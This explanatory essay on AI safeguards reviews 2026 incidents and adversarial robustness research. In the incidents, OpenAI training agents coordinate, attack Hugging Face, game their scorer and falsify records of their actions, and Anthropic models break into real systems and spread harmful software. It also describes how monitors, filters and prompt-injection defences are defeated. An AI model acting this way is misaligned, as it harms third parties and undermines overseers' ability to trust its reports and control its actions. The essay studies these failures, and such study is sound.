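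Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. So a system may search for flaws in how it is graded without attacking its overseers at every opportunity.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In Zhao's experiment, the training algorithm found the judge's errors and the policy only repeated them. In July 2026, trained agents searched for failures themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a specified weakness to retrieve a secret string. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

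OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning.

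Many of the agents had exercises that were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness could not be exploited. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the exercises. But they had read a published description of the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each string. They spent days trying to defeat that check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

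The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, writes that the agents also wanted to find particular solutions and obtain shared equipment or login details.

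The agents behaved very much like Turner's first child. They looked for errors in the scorer, and when they lacked information about it, they went outside their assigned task to get it. The case also has all four parts of a worst-case argument. The agents did the searching, and their target was the scorer and then another company's computers. Their attack set was whatever they could do from where they were, with no perturbation budget, and there are records of the search.

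There is much less evidence of hostility towards people. Agents did extensive research on falsifying the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the records contained false entries. Greenblatt describes the false entries the investigators saw as tests that were easy to notice. The agents aimed this work at the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a harmful code change with a misleading description. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join.

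These findings about motive should be read with some caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, and had to leave out related events before and after the week they studied. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also relied heavily on AI to read the records, including a model that had taken a small part in the attack. One AI analyst failed to make clear that the misleading code change was deceptive, and a bias of that kind would make deception look rarer than it was.

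Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* raised some of these complaints. One also blamed the benchmark, which told agents to hack, implied strict grading and, by the commenter's account of the report, had 30 to 40% impossible targets. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary work. But the agents did search, and developers can easily set an impossible task by accident.

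### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now judges that the models were misaligned because they showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and were reckless, pursuing the task when it could cause harm.

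In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

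The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth went differently. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that they were a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. It carried on in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

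Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, though it had not yet examined the fourth case as closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The findings on the four cases do not cover that incident.

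Turner had allowed for something like biased reasoning. He suggested that one of an agent's motives might lead it to frame a plan so that the plan also appeals to its other motives, as when someone who wants a gold laptop reasons that buying it would help the economy. He expected this to disappear in sufficiently intelligent agents. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, which fits his expectation, but it suspects that changes in training are responsible. Mythos 5, which was among its most capable models, did unusually badly on biased reasoning.

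Anthropic tested helper models that monitor another model by reading its reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled them too. Other safeguards, which can block actions as they happen, would have caught it. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to fool a monitor, so a main system can apparently defeat a helper with an argument it produced for some other purpose.

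Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This doesn't give a useful failure rate, because the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always said, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

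### A blocked task as a motive

The 2026 incidents largely meet the demand for evidence that trained systems search for failures. Systems from two companies pursued a score or a task by routes their designers had not planned for, and breached other people's security to do it. A task they could not complete by the permitted routes was enough to prompt this, without hostility towards anyone.

The incidents don't establish that any of these systems had a settled hostile aim, meaning a harmful goal it would keep across tasks and protect from correction. Their conduct stayed tied to the exercises, some agents declined or stopped, and a hint about authorisation greatly changed Opus 4.7's behaviour. A system with a hostile aim would have had little reason to expose itself for the sake of a benchmark. But it might behave well in these exercises for the same reason, so the lack of concealment in the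 cases that came to light is only weak evidence that no system conceals anything.

Motives are hard to establish even with complete records. Anthropic found that written reasoning can be incomplete or self-serving, and Google's accidental penalty shows that training can remove the parts that reveal motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training and use produced them. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

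For the safeguard argument, whether an agent is hostile or just blocked from finishing a task affects how much harm to expect more than whether to expect it to search for failures. The agent that maintains a company's servers might disable the monitor because the monitor keeps rejecting a repair. It would have no reason to destroy the backups unless they also kept it from finishing the job. An agent that wanted to harm the company would target the backups first.

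## What experiments show when attackers may use any input

An agent trying to evade or disable a monitor could use any command available to it, not just small variations on known ones. Experiments can partly show whether the monitor would still work. Since 2018, several groups have dropped the perturbation budget and let attackers use any picture, move or text.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two months after the 2018 critique, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest that set no limit on how much attackers could alter an image. The task was to tell whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, which people find trivial. The paper came from researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, including Goodfellow, Olsson and Christiano.

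A defender would submit a program that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would get its code and parameters and could send in any picture. The defence would be broken if the program confidently called a picture a bicycle when every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

The human judges supplied the correct label for each attacked picture, as the norm ball does in the standard game. Because the judges' time was limited, each team could submit only ten attacks a day.

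The rules let the program abstain on every attacked picture. To stop it from abstaining on everything, they required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The program therefore only had to avoid being confidently wrong about attacked pictures, not classify them correctly.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that adjust pixels and one that shifts and rotates the picture. They expected some entrants to beat these attacks with tricks that would fail against any other attack. The main contest would begin once someone had clearly beaten all three.

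The contest doesn't seem to have moved past its warm-up. In May 2024, the project's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still described the warm-up as under way. The contest therefore produced no evidence about unrestricted attacks. One of Google's entries from October 2018 scored 98.8% on its best test and 2.5% on its worst, even though the scoring let it skip a fifth of the pictures. The contest may have stalled because the warm-up was too hard, or because few researchers wanted to spend months classifying pictures of birds and bicycles.

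### Robots that fall over

Games avoid the need for judges, because the rules decide who has won. They also provide a natural attack set, the legal moves.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by having them play against each other. Earlier attacks on such systems had altered the robot's sensor readings directly. Gleave told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that anyone with that much control over a robot would have much easier ways of breaking it. His team's attacker could control only the opposing robot's body.

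In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against a frozen copy of the runner, without access to the runner's parameters and with less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, yet it won 86% of the time.

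The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. Without this information, the runner beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time but lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time. So the attack worked through what the runner saw, not through physical contact. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of its games.

Attacks were less reliable when the attacker was more tightly limited. In simulated sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the attacking robot learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Limits on the attacker's possible actions can therefore give the target some protection, even without a perturbation budget.

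Training the runner further against the contorted blocker protected it from that blocker. When the researchers repeated their attack, they found another blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically getting in its way. They found this hopeful because the new blocker had to obstruct the runner, as the game intends, and more rounds of training might remove more of the tricks.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

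The robots were far less skilled than a human athlete, which might explain their weakness. Gleave told Filan that he expected Go programs to be much harder to attack, because they look several moves ahead and an attacker would have to fool them even after they had calculated the consequences of a mistake.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of visits measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any person.

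The attacking program trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could get the network's evaluation of any position but could not see the network's parameters or gradients. Using 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it learned to make the version without search pass too early, and won 99.9% of games against it. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

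They repeated the attack against this repaired version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games against the ordinary version at 4,096 visits.

Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but people can learn its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, in one case after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

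Gleave was partly right about looking ahead. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits and to 72% at ten million, but the longer search takes over an hour a move on good home equipment.

These results support the proxy argument. KataGo's estimate of who is winning is a proxy, and a search limited only by the rules of Go found positions where that estimate was badly wrong, despite KataGo's great skill in ordinary games. The failures were benign in Christiano's sense, because KataGo merely played badly.

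The conditions favoured the attacker, however, because KataGo was not updated while the attacker played it repeatedly. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for KataGo. He said that an opponent who could wipe his memory after each game of chess would probably find a way to make him do something incredibly stupid too.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions containing the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half as much computing as before, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

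In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network from the one KataGo uses. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's kind judges groups of stones by local patterns and might therefore misjudge a large ring.

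| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| The same | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
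| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack after more training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, all the settings except the 32-visit one are above the level that Tseng and colleagues count as superhuman. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attacks it had trained on, but none withstood every attacker trained against it afterwards. Most of the new attacks were still rings, but with a different size or group of stones inside. People find these variations no harder to deal with than the original.

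The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table stopped improving at a 4% win rate when its opponent used 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had beaten an undefended KataGo almost every time. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any known attack takes little computing. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

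### A filter for injuries in stories

At Christiano's suggestion, Redwood Research tried to reach very high reliability on a task with a deliberately simple definition of catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, and it counts as a catastrophe if someone gets hurt in that sentence. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates the chance that each proposed sentence contains an injury and rejects the sentence if that chance is above a cut-off.

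*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) reports that a classifier missed two of the 2,447 sentences describing an injury in a set of about 100,000 ordinary sentences. This reduced the share of sentences with an injury that got through from about 2.4% to 0.002%, roughly a thousandfold. The cut-off was set at around 0.2%, so the classifier rejected anything slightly suspicious, including about a quarter of harmless sentences. Even so, readers comparing filtered and unfiltered stories liked them almost equally.

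Next, paid contractors tried to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier would accept. They could write anything and did not have to stay close to a starting sentence. A software tool suggested replacement words that would lower the classifier's score. The researchers trained the classifier on thousands of the attacks that succeeded and measured how long it took to find another.

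| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed among 2,447 ordinary ones | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find one without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

So training on attacks roughly doubled the attacker's work and made no measurable difference to ordinary failures. The thousandfold improvement came from the strict cut-off, which the classifier already had. (With only two or three misses in 100,000 sentences, the test couldn't have detected a modest improvement anyway.)

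This clearly shows that failures can be easy to find even when the average record is good. Redwood estimated that finding one by paying people to label random sentences would cost about $10,000, whereas finding one with the tool cost about $8.

Redwood first presented the project as progress. One reader replied that they had hoped attacks would become many orders of magnitude harder, and a doubling fell well short of that. If every round of training doubled the time needed to find an attack, it would take 13 rounds to get from 13 minutes to about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. The reader suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. A member of the team answered that a few thousand examples were not many for such a small model, and that the team had made more progress on the attack than on the defence.

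The team later wrote that its announcement had been too positive. After publication, one researcher used the tool to construct, in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%. The team also found that the classifier had learned little from its training on attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the attacks held back for testing.

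The team also didn't regard the project as proof that the approach can't work. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a sentence implying that someone had died earlier, so the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with their best tools, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

A reader showed that GPT-3, a much larger model, noticed the exploding eyes when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the researcher had designed the sentence to fool a different model. A fair test would be to attack GPT-3 itself and see how long it took to succeed.

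### Language models under attack

Attacks on language models rarely have a perturbation budget. A person attempting a jailbreak may write anything. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make an AI assistant act against its user by planting text in something the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested the defences with a fixed list of old attacks or with automated attacks designed for something else. The team adapted its attacks to each defence. Its programs tried an attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than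 90% of the time.

Some of the defences only add instructions to the prompt that tell the model which text to trust. Two of these let through as few as 1% of a standard set of prompt injections, but more than 95% of attacks that adapted to the defence. Another defence, which trained the model on known attacks, let through 2% of the standard set and 96% of the adaptive attacks.

Filters matter most to the safeguard argument, because a filter does much the same job as the monitor that reviews an agent's commands. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters. Three failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have rejected many harmless texts. The researchers still consider filters useful against unskilled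 attackers.

They also held a competition with over 500 human contestants, who beat every defence they faced, even with limited information about it. On a selected group of tests, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison predates the AI hacking agents of 2026, so people may no longer be ahead.

The programs refined their attacks over many tries, so the success rates don't measure the chance that a single attempt would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could be beaten at all, whatever resources that took. Some attacks also used the filter's own confidence score as feedback. These are the generous assumptions that Apruzzese and colleagues criticised. The agent that is removed from its task after one blocked command would have none of these advantages,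 while an agent that could practise on a copy of its monitor would have nearly all of them.

Attackers gained less from knowing how a defence worked than its designers had hoped. One defence runs the assistant a second time with a hidden dummy task and checks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

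### Does the unsolved small-budget problem make the larger one hopeless?

If researchers can't protect an image classifier from tiny changes to an image after a decade of trying, protecting an AI system from every possible input may look hopeless. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) comes close to this conclusion, arguing that if the field can't make progress on narrow, formal problems, "we have little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges" of securing language models.

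Carlini's evidence for slow progress, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, was a plot of the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 over time. The curve had flattened since 2020, when it looked like a straight line that would reach about 90% by the time of his talk four years later. For this reason, he advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial-example problem.

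The current record is somewhat more encouraging and shows slow but real progress. The best score has risen from 46% in 2017 to about 76% in 2026. If people would score about 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, the field has closed about two-thirds of the gap to human performance in nine years, though this is only approximate because the scores come from different attacks.

Carlini also suggested that his field may have made its problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model and letting it change any pixel. If so, the lack of progress is partly due to these assumptions, which work on other problems needn't make.

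The inference also has a logical gap. Let N be all the pictures inside the norm balls, A a larger attack set that contains them, and ℓ(x) the loss on input x. Then

$$\max_{x\in N}\ell(x)\ \le\ \max_{x\in A}\ell(x)$$

If the loss stays the same, a larger attack set cannot improve the worst case. But preventing catastrophes requires a different function, c(x), which is large only for disasters. The inequality does not determine how the largest c over A compares with the largest ℓ over N. Allowing more attacks makes the problem harder, but counting fewer answers as failures makes it easier, so the net effect depends on the task.

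Christiano's wide safety margin relies on this difference between mistakes and disasters. The rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest also reflect the difference, because they let a program abstain.

A Go program can't safely decline an input, because it has to play or pass and every lost game counts as a failure. Tseng and colleagues consider Go unusually favourable to defenders, since the programs are superhuman and the attacker has few legal moves, so they conclude that open-ended tasks will probably be harder to defend. That may be right for tasks where the system has to perform well on every input, but it doesn't follow for tasks where the system can safely decline.

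Rando and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that jailbreaks might be easier to defend against than adversarial images. An image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid giving instructions for a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Some defences check the model's internal state for signs of the forbidden behaviour, but similar methods for detecting adversarial images failed once researchers designed attacks against them.

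Carlini, too, thought that text might be easier to defend than images, even if text defences are harder to test. With text, an attacker chooses from a limited vocabulary instead of adjusting about a million continuous values.

Where researchers have tested a safety margin, it has worked well on ordinary inputs but badly against deliberate searches for failures. Redwood's classifier could be set strictly enough to reject a quarter of harmless sentences with almost no loss in story quality, and it missed almost no ordinary injuries. A person with the right tool still needed less than half an hour to get an injury past it. The wide margin did not make up for the small model's occasional failures of reading comprehension.

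Redwood's researchers drew a distinction much like Christiano's between benign and malign failures. Their classifier could fail to flag an injury just by misunderstanding a sentence, even if it was "trying its best". The disasters that worry them most, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and feeding its operators false information, require great skill. A system skilled enough to do that should also be able to avoid doing it, if training gives it the right incentives. They wanted future experiments to use tasks in which only a competent model could cause the catastrophe.

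Jailbreaks are closer to such a task than injuries in stories are, because a model needs some competence to give useful instructions for causing harm. The defences also failed against jailbreaks, but the harmful goal came from the person writing the prompt. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may behave differently when the goal is its own.
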